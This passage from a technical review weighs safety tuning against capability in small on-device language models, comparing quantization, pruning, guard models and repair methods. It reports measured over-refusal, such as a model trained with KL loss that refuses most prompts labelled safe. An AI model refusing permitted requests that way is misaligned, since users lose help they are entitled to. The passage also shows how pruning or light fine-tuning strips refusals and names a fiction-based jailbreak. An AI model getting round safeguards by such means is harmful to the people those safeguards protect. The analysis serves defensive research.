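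Measured over-refusal also depends on how researchers count refusals. A safety classifier such as Llama Guard will pass a polite refusal because the text is safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) usually found less over-refusal with Llama Guard than with a search for stock phrases like "I can't". Earlier work had found that the phrase search agreed closely with human judgement. A phrase search would miss the nonsense that circuit breakers can produce, so Zou and colleagues also looked for answers with unusual perplexity.

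### Circuit breakers on reasoning models

Zou and colleagues tested arithmetic with GSM8K, but none of these 2024 studies tested models that write long chains of thought. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, OpenThinker-7B and three distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared circuit breakers, fine-tuning on SafeChain with extra reasoning examples, and their own method, SafeReAct.

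SafeReAct starts from the idea that reasoning training has masked the model's caution without removing it. When the researchers deleted the weights that mattered most for reasoning and less for safety, two of the models became much safer. Deleting 20% of the weights at random had no such effect. The method uses this finding in three steps:

1. Make a copy of the model without those reasoning weights.
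2. Using LoRA, train the original model so that its representations of harmful prompts match the copy's.
3. At the same time, keep its representations of about 1,000 worked reasoning problems close to what they were.

SafeReAct uses the same schedule as circuit breakers, with the safety loss dominant at first. The main difference is that circuit breakers push harmful representations away from where they were, while SafeReAct pulls them towards a state in which the model already refuses. Li and colleagues report that SafeChain takes more than ten times the resources to train that either other method does.

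Each cell gives the GSM8K score, the MATH-500 score and the share of harmful requests in JailbreakBench that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 92 / 83 / 45% | 92 / 82 / 47% | 71 / 70 / 8% | 91 / 81 / 1% |
| R1-8B | 88 / 81 / 33% | 85 / 79 / 2% | 63 / 66 / 27% | 87 / 80 / 0% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 93 / 78 / 43% | 85 / 73 / 41% | 79 / 69 / 9% | 91 / 76 / 0% |
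| R1-14B | 94 / 85 / 23% | 86 / 82 / 17% | 81 / 75 / 7% | 94 / 84 / 0% |

The study describes the loss from circuit breakers on OpenThinker-7B and R1-14B as nearly 10%. In its table, both models lose 8 points on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 OpenThinker-7B loses 5 points and R1-14B loses 3. Eight points on GSM8K is over 100 questions, far more than chance variation in the questions would produce. Neither model became much safer. On R1-7B, circuit breakers lowered scores by almost nothing but did not improve safety. They worked on JailbreakBench only for R1-8B, which lost 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500.

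Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful answers in the circuit breaker set differ too much from what the other three models write. They may also have used the wrong settings for circuit breakers, because they kept the same layers and LoRA setup as for SafeReAct instead of tuning them separately.

The study's reported loss of about 20% for SafeChain needs similar caution. The losses were 13 to 25 points on GSM8K and 9 to 15 on MATH-500. R1-7B lost 21 and 13 points in this study, but its average loss from SafeChain was below 2 points in experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Those experiments mostly used different tests, but a gap this large probably comes from the training settings. SafeReAct's advantage over SafeChain may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

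SafeReAct itself never lowered a score by more than 2 points, a drop too small for GSM8K or MATH-500 to detect reliably in one model. Seven of its eight scores fell and none rose, so there is probably a small loss. The loss may be larger than the table shows, because the result depends on the constant α. With R1-7B, the researchers tried four values and reported the one with the best GSM8K score, 91. The other three gave 86 to 88, a loss of 4 to 6 points, with equally good safety. Choosing a setting by its test score makes the method look better than it would on new problems.

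SafeReAct uses worked problems from LIMO, a mathematics dataset, to protect reasoning, and both of its reasoning tests are in mathematics. The study has no results for programming or science. It also applies the method to a medical model, with medical examples in place of LIMO. Harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%.

SafeReAct raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests by at most 2 points, to no more than 4%. That is an excellent result if the count is right. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases taken from earlier work on attacks, which may miss some of the ways reasoning models decline. They found that the original R1-8B refused only 2% of the requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the same model refused 6.8% of them.

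### What near zero has meant so far

The best evidence that robustness training can leave performance almost unchanged is for circuit breakers on two ordinary instruct models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their average scores on short tests fell by at most half a point, with one training run each. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose by 1.4 and 4 points, and probably by more for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues compared three methods on four reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only SafeReAct made all four much safer while lowering their reasoning scores by 2 points or less, and both reasoning tests were in mathematics. They also applied SafeReAct to two 32-billion-parameter models but reported no reasoning scores for them.

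None of these studies tried circuit breakers, latent adversarial training or SafeReAct on a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and most phone models are smaller than that. Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the two smaller models that went through continuous adversarial training (CAT), lost between 0.6 and 1.2 points on MT-Bench. Losses under CAT at 7 billion parameters fell both above and below that range, so small size may not be the reason. *HarmBench* found no link between size and resistance to attack within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and attributed the large differences between families to training. A 2-billion-parameter model with circuit breakers and a suitable retain set might therefore do as well as Llama-3-8B did with them. Testing this would take little training time, since Zou and colleagues needed only 20 minutes for a model four times that size.

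## What quantization and pruning do to a safety-tuned model

After safety training, developers usually still have to shrink a model to fit it on a phone. They can do this by rounding its weights (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). Either could undo part of the safety training, and repairing the damage could further reduce the model's abilities.

### Rounding to a grid

In its simplest form, quantization at b bits replaces each weight with the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced values. Developers usually ship small models at 4 bits, which gives 16 values. This saves memory and time on a phone, and the model keeps most of its knowledge.

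In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger tested two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to round a model's weights with as little change to its output as possible. Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU, but 3 to 5 on GSM8K and 8 to 10 on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1 point on MMLU, almost nothing on GSM8K and about 3 points on MATH-500. Quantization can therefore lower reasoning scores as much as many safety recipes do.

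A safety update can be much smaller than the gap between the values that quantization allows. Suppose that a model's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At 4 bits, the 16 allowed values are 0.2/15, or about 0.013, apart. If safety training raises every weight by 0.001, most weights still round to the same value as before, but about one in thirteen (0.001/0.013) rounds to the next value up. The average change is still 0.001. But rounding also moves each weight by up to half a step in either direction, and the typical error is the step divided by √12, or about 0.004, which is four times the safety update.

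| Bits | Values | Step | Weights that the update changes | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0008 | all | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 1 in 13 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.029 | 1 in 29 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.067 | 1 in 67 | 0.019 |

This is less alarming than it looks because a model's behaviour depends on sums over many weights. Over 4,096 weights, updates in the same direction add up to about 4.1, while independent rounding errors mostly cancel and leave about 0.25.

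The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement. It assumes evenly spread weights, whereas real weights cluster around zero. Real formats also give each small group of weights its own grid, which makes the steps finer where the weights are small.

### Does safety fail before ability?

In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three 13-billion-parameter models and tested them on MMLU and eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and ethics. At 8 bits, all but one of the scores stayed within 3 points of the original. The models remained about as trustworthy at 4 bits. At 3 bits, a lower precision than most phone models use, several of the trust scores fell significantly while ordinary performance did not.

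In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found problems at higher precision. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods. AWQ involves no further training, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also fine-tune the model on a small dataset. The table shows how often the quantized Llama answered harmful requests when that dataset contained ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Before quantization, the rate was 0.3%.

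| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

The dataset mattered even more. With ten examples of harmful answers, the 4-bit rates for the three methods that fine-tune rose to between 71% and 85%. Ten examples that contained nothing toxic but encouraged the model to obey had almost the same effect. MT-Bench conversation scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

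Rounding probably wasn't the main cause, though. Among the methods that fine-tune the model, the 8-bit versions were nearly as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, although their rounding error is about one-seventeenth as large. Fine-tuning alone can do this much harm. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama model on ten ordinary instructions without quantizing it, and it then answered 53% of harmful requests.

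AWQ gives a cleaner test because it involves no fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues altered how Llama picks its tokens, 4-bit AWQ raised its rate of harmful answers by 4.5 to 17.3 points under matching sampling settings. The 8-bit increases were almost as large, which is hard to explain by rounding. Chen and colleagues report a rise from 29.8% to 42.4% with AWQ, but those two figures come from different sampling settings.

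Some small models seem to lose much more. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters in several formats. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, all at 4 bits, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality held up. Quality was measured with BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer.

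| Model | Method | Change in quality | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A second AI judge agreed that all of these versions had become less safe. But the results don't show that safety failed before reasoning did, because BERTScore doesn't measure reasoning, and von Rad and colleagues found that these same methods can weaken reasoning. An 8-point improvement in quality from quantization is also odd, so the 1-billion-parameter versions may have differed from the original in something besides their weights, such as the prompt format.

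The quantization format made a large difference. Kadadekar also tested all six models in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal devices. According to his AI judge, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points with Q4_K_M. The largest change with AWQ was 57 points.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss other kinds of damage too. When Meta ran parts of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in FP8, an 8-bit number format, benchmark scores were often as good as at 16 bits, but the model occasionally produced corrupted answers. Unusual tokens such as dates could produce very large internal values, and scaling to fit them rounded many smaller values to zero. Meta capped the scaling factor, then used a reward model to score 100,000 responses from the FP8 and 16-bit versions, and the two sets of scores were very similar. A check this large can catch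 rare failures, because if one answer in 1,000 were corrupted, 100,000 responses would include about 100 corrupted ones, while a GSM8K run would include only about one.

### Is the rounding error just noise?

If rounding acts like random noise, its effect on safety should average out, as in the worked example. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using the default 4-bit format of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software.

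Quantizing to 4 bits affected the models differently. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B completed it 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points (interval 6 to 33) instead of 6. Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant on a different test, which used 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening. It complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly on either test, and no model changed significantly at 8 bits after correction for multiple comparisons.

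Llama's refusal rate also rose 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, while staying about the same on plainly worded ones. Its lower compliance therefore doesn't mean it became better at recognizing danger.

Kaya then made copies of the two affected models with artificial rounding errors as large as the real ones. Some copies used the real errors in shuffled order, and others used random numbers. The average change in behaviour was only +0.4 points for the Qwen copies and −1.1 for the Llama copies, though individual Llama copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, the estimated change in behaviour also reversed in both models, though neither reversed change was significant on its own.

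Treating rounding error as random noise works on average over many possible roundings, but a developer ships only one, and its particular errors can push refusals up or down. The size of the error doesn't indicate the direction. A copy of Llama with half the real rounding error complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often, even though the probability it gave to the original model's ordinary answers had barely changed. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M didn't shift either model significantly. Kaya ran no reasoning or knowledge benchmark, so changes in those abilities might have tracked the shifts better.

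*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of quantization after training and describes their evidence as inconclusive. The studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of rounding.

### Deleting weights

Wei and colleagues used pruning to find out how many weights a model needs for refusing. They scored each weight w by

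importance = |w × gradient of the loss|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They did this once for refusals of harmful requests and once for answers to ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that scored highly for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of the weights made Llama-2-7B-chat answer nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Another method, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix, made the model answer 71% of plain harmful requests while accuracy stayed at 58%.

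The other 97% of the weights still matter for safety. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%. The 3% result shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities. Ordinary pruning could cause this by accident if a developer uses only harmless text to choose which weights to delete, because the weights that matter only for refusing will look useless.

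Pruning can also leave safety intact or improve it. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores made the model slightly more resistant to attack, while accuracy stayed largely stable. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) report that moderate pruning with Wanda, a common method, made Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral chat models harder to jailbreak without lowering benchmark scores. The benefit depended on how safe the model was before pruning. *Compressed but Compromised?* also found more resistance after pruning 10% to 30% of the weights or quantizing down to 4 bits, and less after heavier compression. Some of this resistance could be over-refusal, as it partly was in Kaya's Llama model.

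Heavy pruning damages general ability as well as safety. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, removing half the weights with Wanda lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 61 to 41 and its GSM8K score from 77 to 19. Qwen2.5-7B lost less, falling from 87 to 76 on GSM8K. A stricter pattern, which removes two weights from every group of four so that some chips can run the model faster, lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 4.

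Hong and colleagues also found that pruning half the weights significantly reduced trustworthiness. A 16-bit model with half its weights pruned still takes up at least as much memory as an unpruned 8-bit model, and twice as much as a 4-bit one. For a phone, 4-bit quantization saves more memory than this pruning and usually does far less damage.

### When to repair the safety

Developers usually finish safety training and then quantize. If the 4-bit version tests as less safe, the simplest remedy is to try another 4-bit format, which needs no further training. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, but that can mean using a smaller, less capable model. A phone with room for a 3-billion-parameter model at 8 bits could hold a 6-billion-parameter one at 4 bits. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 6.4 points lower on MMLU than the 13-billion-parameter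 version, a larger loss than most safety recipes cause.

A developer can also quantize first and repair the model afterwards, but rounding again can erase the repair. In the rounding example, the quantized weights sit exactly on the grid, so if a repair adds 0.001 to each one, rounding returns every weight to its old value. To last, a repair has to move weights by more than half a step, or the developer has to store it separately at higher precision.

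Chen and colleagues propose a repair method, Q-resafe, that uses DPO to train the quantized model to prefer the original model's answer to each prompt over its own. The method trains a separate update and rounds it before adding it to the quantized weights. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, chosen with the same importance score that Wei and colleagues used. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after repair.

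| Version | Harmful answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 0.3% | 6.65 |
| 4 bits, no repair | 42.2% | 6.4 |
| Repair of the top 20% of weights | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| Repair of the top 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| Repair of all weights | 1.6% | 7.3 |

The repair did not visibly reduce capability, and MT-Bench conversation scores rose above the original model's. But the repair trained the model on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, so the MT-Bench gain is weak evidence about other abilities. The main results don't include scores for mathematics or factual knowledge, so losses there could have gone unnoticed. Ordinary DPO made a QLoRA-quantized model just as safe as Q-resafe did, with 2.4% harmful answers, so the main benefit of choosing which weights to update was shorter training (1.2 GPU hours instead of 3.8).

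Chen and colleagues also tried a training-free version for AWQ that keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. It brought harmful answers under altered sampling back to about the original rate, and its MT-Bench score was 6.52, within 0.01 of plain AWQ's score. If they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, their default, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight. At that average, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 9.8 GB instead of 3.5 GB, too much for most phones.

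*Q-realign* (2026) repairs a model's safety during quantization. It adjusts the rounding settings in each layer to restore the internal separation between safe and unsafe content that fine-tuning has blurred. The paper reports that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model recovered its safety within 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card and kept its accuracy on its fine-tuning task. This result doesn't show whether the model lost other abilities.

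A third approach, quantization-aware training, switches rounding on during training so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. With LLM-QAT at 4 bits, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.71 on MT-Bench, slightly above the original, but dropped from 71.4 to 66.5 on AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality. The quantized model also answered 16.9% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training generally preserves safety better than quantizing afterwards, provided the training data is harmless. Their own figures are mixed, because they also class QLoRA as quantization-aware, and it was the least safe method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reviews earlier work in which quantization-aware training instead tended to weaken safety.

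Both conclusions could be right for the data they rest on. Quantization-aware training is a form of fine-tuning, so it can erase a model's refusals if its examples include none. Adding DPO afterwards lowered LLM-QAT's rate of harmful answers to 1.5%, but Chen and colleagues give no capability scores for that version. They suggest that future work mix safety examples into the quantization-aware training itself, which might avoid the extra step, but they did not test this.

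### Do the costs add up?

Whether safety tuning and quantization make each other worse depends on

extra cost = cost of both − cost of safety tuning alone − cost of quantization alone

Suppose safety tuning alone lowers a model's score by 3 points and quantization alone lowers it by 4. If doing both lowers it by 7, the effects are additive. A drop of 5 means that they overlap, perhaps because both make the model fail the same difficult questions, and a drop of 10 means that they compound. Measuring this takes four versions of the model, with and without safety tuning, each with and without quantization. Because the test compares two drops in score, the combined drop on GSM8K would have to exceed the sum of the separate drops by about 3.4 points for the difference to be detectable, under the same assumptions as before.

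Hong and colleagues came close to testing whether the losses from safety tuning and compression compound. They compressed both the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. At 8 bits, MMLU changed by at most 0.2 points in either model. Pruning half the weights lowered the chat model's score by 13 to 19 points and the pretrained model's by 18 to 26, and the pretrained model lost more with each of the three pruning methods. This suggests that the losses overlap and gives no sign that they compound. But chat training involves much more than safety, the models are larger than those used on phones, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge.

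Reasoning is more of a concern, since both processes can reduce it. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If safety tuning has already made a model less sure of each step, the same errors could change more of its answers. None of these studies has tested that on a small reasoning model at 4 bits. The model could also lose more capability if quantization weakens refusals and the developer has to do a second round of safety training.

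Quantization probably weakens safety more in smaller models. Kadadekar's 1-billion-parameter Llama lost about three times as many refusals as the 3-billion-parameter one with the same methods, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost fewer still. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* cites earlier work in which the safety of smaller models varied more from one quantization method to another. The rounding example implies a modest effect of this kind, because rounding errors cancel less completely in sums over fewer weights. A coordinated update would be about 12 times the combined rounding error over 2,048 weights and 24 times over 8,192.

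The choice of quantization format can matter more than model size. The refusal rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama fell by over 60 points with AWQ and GPTQ but changed by less than 3 points with Q4_K_M, according to Kadadekar's AI judge. These results cover only safety, so they don't show whether a safety-tuned model loses more reasoning ability or knowledge to quantization because it is small.

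## Leaving safety to a separate guard model

A developer can leave a model's weights unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe requests or answers. The guard doesn't change the answers it lets through. The developer can update it without retraining the main model, and it keeps working even if quantization has weakened the main model's own refusals.

On a benchmark, the only way left to lose points is for the guard to block right answers:

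capability cost = score before × share of right answers blocked

If a model scores 80 and the guard blocks 2% of its right answers, the score drops by 1.6 points. Few arithmetic problems or history questions sound dangerous, so on most tests the loss should be close to zero for main models of any size. In principle, a developer could then skip safety tuning and avoid its drawbacks. However, a guard uses memory, adds delay and blocks some harmless requests, and most capability tests don't measure these effects.

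### Checking requests and checking answers

An input check classifies the request before the main model starts. Blocking a request then avoids generating an answer, but the guard has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would do harm. An output check classifies the request and the answer together. It can pass a harmless answer to an alarming question, such as one about the history of poison gas, and catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. However, most guards need the whole answer before they can classify it.

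Developers also disagree about which requests to block. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), existing test sets label requests less consistently than answers, probably because some label borderline requests safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely. The report's Qwen3Guard models therefore have a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Content with this label counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

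### Guards small enough for a phone

Meta designed one of its guard models for phones. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) started from a Llama model with about one billion parameters, removed 4 of its 16 layers, narrowed the others, and trained it with 4-bit rounding. They also cut the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to 20, because a guard only needs to output "safe" or "unsafe" and a category number. The resulting model takes up 440 MB and produced its first token within 2.5 seconds on a Motorola Razr phone.

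The table compares it with other models on Meta's internal test set. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items the guard flags).

| Model | Size | English F1 | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% |
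| GPT-4, without extra training | – | 0.805 | 15.2% |

Compression did no visible harm in English. Across eight other languages, the compressed guard's F1 score was at least as high as the uncompressed 2.8 GB guard's in four, and its false positive rate wasn't lower in any of the eight. In German, it flagged 13.5% of harmless items, compared with 6% for the uncompressed guard. These figures don't support Fedorov and colleagues' claim that the compressed guard did better in five of the eight languages.

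The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, which would take up about 0.3 GB at 4 bits. Its average F1 was 88.1 on seven sets of English requests and 82.0 on seven sets of answers. These averages use the better of its modes on each test, an advantage that other developers' guards didn't have. In strict mode on every test, it averaged 84.7 on requests, slightly below WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0), two open guards with 7 billion parameters, but well above Llama Guard 3-8B (79.4). On answers it averaged 81.6, still higher than every larger guard from other developers in the comparison.

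Guard models' rankings change a lot between tests. Google's ShieldGemma-9B averaged 70.4 on those English requests. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it averaged 86.0, ahead of the smallest Qwen3Guard (82.6 in loose mode) and the paper's own 0.6-billion-parameter guard (83.6).

A guard that only sorts requests into two groups can be far smaller. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 15 million parameters, or about 30 MB at 16 bits. It took about 135 milliseconds per request on three phones. On a test set from its developers' own data, it misclassified 2.9% of one class of requests and 1.6% of the other, so it blocked at most about 3% of the harmless ones. Seven small models gave on average 87% fewer unsafe responses when the guard screened their requests.

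Nakka and colleagues also report 94% filtering accuracy, second only to ShieldGemma among the guards they compared. But both test sets contained only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The guard stopped every request that used DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in layers of fiction. It may have learned to recognize the harmful content or only the fictional format, and testing it on harmless stories in the same format would help show which.

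Small guards probably don't need to reason before deciding. Na (2026) trained a light classifier and a reasoning guard on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy (*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*). At very low false positive rates, the light classifier caught far more of the harmful material than the reasoning guard.

### Memory, computation and delay

In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, measured how much memory and computation a guard adds to a small model. They paired four main models with Llama Guard 3-1B as an output check and quantized all the models to 4 bits. On the 400 harmful prompts in HarmBench, the guard raised a one-billion-parameter Llama's share of safe responses from 71% to 99%. It also doubled memory use and increased computation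 per token from 2.15 to 4.60 billion operations.

| Main model | Alone | With guard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2.15 | 4.60 | 114% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.84 | 5.28 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.55 | 7.00 | 54% |
| Llama 3B | 6.24 | 8.68 | 39% |

The guard adds about the same amount of work whatever the size of the main model, so the relative increase is largest for the smallest models. Alfarra and colleagues say that adding a guard doubles the work, but that is true only when the main model has about one billion parameters.

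The number of operations also overstates the delay a guard adds, because a guard reading a finished answer can process many tokens each time it fetches its weights from memory, while the main model generates only one token per fetch. Doubling the operations therefore does not necessarily double the waiting time or battery use.

Memory is harder to get around. The fair comparison is with the best model that the phone could run if it had no guard:

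opportunity cost = score of the largest model that fits alone − score of the largest model that fits beside the guard

At 4 bits per parameter, the 440 MB used by Meta's guard could hold almost 0.9 billion more parameters of the main model. A phone with 2 GB for weights could run a 4-billion-parameter model alone or a 3.1-billion one with the guard. With only 1 GB, it could run a 2-billion model alone or a 1.1-billion one with the guard. Shrinking the main model this much can reduce its ability more than a good safety recipe would, as it did between the two sizes of Llama 2 that Hong and colleagues compared. Testing the same main model with and without the guard would show almost none of this loss, which clearly does affect small models more than large ones.

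A guard that shares weights with the main model would add far fewer parameters than a separate one. *Defensive M2S* (2026) cites earlier work on LoRA-Guard, which reuses what the main model has already learned and so adds only a hundredth to a thousandth as many parameters.

A guard that checks the whole answer also prevents the user from reading any of it until it is complete and approved, which takes over 15 seconds for a 200-token answer on a good phone. Without a guard, the user could start reading almost at once. An input check delays the answer only by the time it takes to classify the request, which is up to 2.5 seconds with Meta's guard on the Razr.

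Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token as it appears and flags the answer after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row. In nearly 86% of test answers, the first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the problem. Working from partial text makes the guard less accurate. The reported average loss is about two points, but the smallest guard's F1 on one multilingual set of requests fell from 74.8 to 64.4. The streaming guard must also run alongside the main model for every token, so it loses the advantage of reading a whole answer at once.

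### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Even a low false positive rate can produce many mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches nine of them but also flags 8.4% of the rest. It would block 83 harmless requests, so nine in ten of its refusals would be wrong. The false positive rate in ordinary use is probably lower than on Meta's test set, which was designed to test a guard, but it would have to be below 1% for most refusals to be right.

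Guard models are especially likely to mistakenly flag harmless questions that use alarming words. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports tests on 238 harmless legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. Of two classifiers not trained for this task, one flagged 85 of the questions and the other flagged 215.

Adding a guard to a model that already refuses too much can only increase its refusals. Alfarra and colleagues gave the three-billion-parameter Llama 2,000 prompts labeled "safe" in the BeaverTails safety dataset. The model refused 27.3% of them on its own and 35.9% with the guard, so the guard blocked about 12% of the answers the model gave on its own. Because the model alone refused so many, some of the prompts may have been harmful despite their label, and some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

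### Replacing the guard with learned vectors

To avoid running a guard on the phone, Alfarra and colleagues used distillation to make the main model imitate the whole guarded system. They froze the model's weights and placed 100 learned vectors, called soft prompts, before the embeddings of the user's prompt. For a one-billion-parameter Llama with a width of 2,048, the vectors contain about 205,000 numbers and take up less than half a megabyte at 16 bits per number. They add about 9% to the computation per token.

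For each training prompt, the original model writes an answer y, and the guard estimates the probability α that it is safe. Training then adjusts the vectors to reduce

loss = −α min(0, log q(y) − log α) − (1 − α) min(0, log q(r) − log(1 − α))

where r is a fixed refusal, and q(y) and q(r) are the probabilities that the model with the vectors gives to the answer and the refusal. The first part preserves answers that the guard considers safe, and the second teaches the model to refuse in place of unsafe ones. Taking the minimum with zero switches off a part once its probability is high enough. If the guard is 95% sure that an answer is safe, training stops encouraging the refusal once its probability reaches 5%.

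The loss is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the distance between the guarded system and the model trained to imitate it were 0.05, their rates of unsafe answers, or of any other yes-or-no outcome, could differ by at most 5 percentage points. Alfarra and colleagues prove a general form of this result. But they train with a substitute that is easier to optimize, so the proof doesn't show how close the trained model comes to the guarded system.

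They also trained vectors with a loss based on KL divergence. The table shows how both versions did on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. The main model was apparently the three-billion-parameter Llama, the study's default. The GSM8K column uses the more flexible method of extracting the final answer, and the IFEval column gives the share of individual instructions the model followed.

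| Version | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| Total variation | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| KL divergence | 45.1 | 67.7 |

Alfarra and colleagues call these losses minimal. That is reasonable for the KL version's 1.2-point loss on IFEval, but not for the GSM8K losses of 4.0 and 7.4 points, or about 53 and 98 of the 1,319 problems. Even if one answer in five had switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be only about 1.2 points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain either loss. The GSM8K losses are 8% and 14% of the original score, larger than those from many recipes that change the weights. The guard would probably have blocked very few arithmetic answers, so imitating it rather than running it saved memory but made the model less capable.

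The KL version's good IFEval score is also misleading, because the model refused 84.6% of the BeaverTails prompts labelled safe. The total variation version refused 36.1%, almost the same as the guarded system. This difference may arise because the total variation loss has a cut-off that limits how far training encourages refusals, while the KL loss does not.

The measured safety gains depend on which model judges the responses. Alfarra and colleagues trained the vectors with Llama Guard 3-1B and scored most of the results with Llama Guard 3-8B. Guards from one family may make the same mistakes, which could also have inflated the guarded model's score of 99%. In an appendix, they used IBM's Granite Guardian-8B as the judge instead. With the total variation vectors, the share of responses it rated safe rose from 92.3% to 98.3% for the one-billion-parameter Llama and from 95.8% to 98.5% for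 the three-billion one. The vectors had less room to improve the smaller model's score under this judge, because Llama Guard had rated only 71% of that model's original responses safe.

A guard can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B this way, with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judging its answers. When safety was the only reward, the model in reasoning mode refused 95% of a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. If that figure covers the whole set, the model must have refused roughly half or more of the harmless prompts. Its score on AIME, a math benchmark, still rose slightly.

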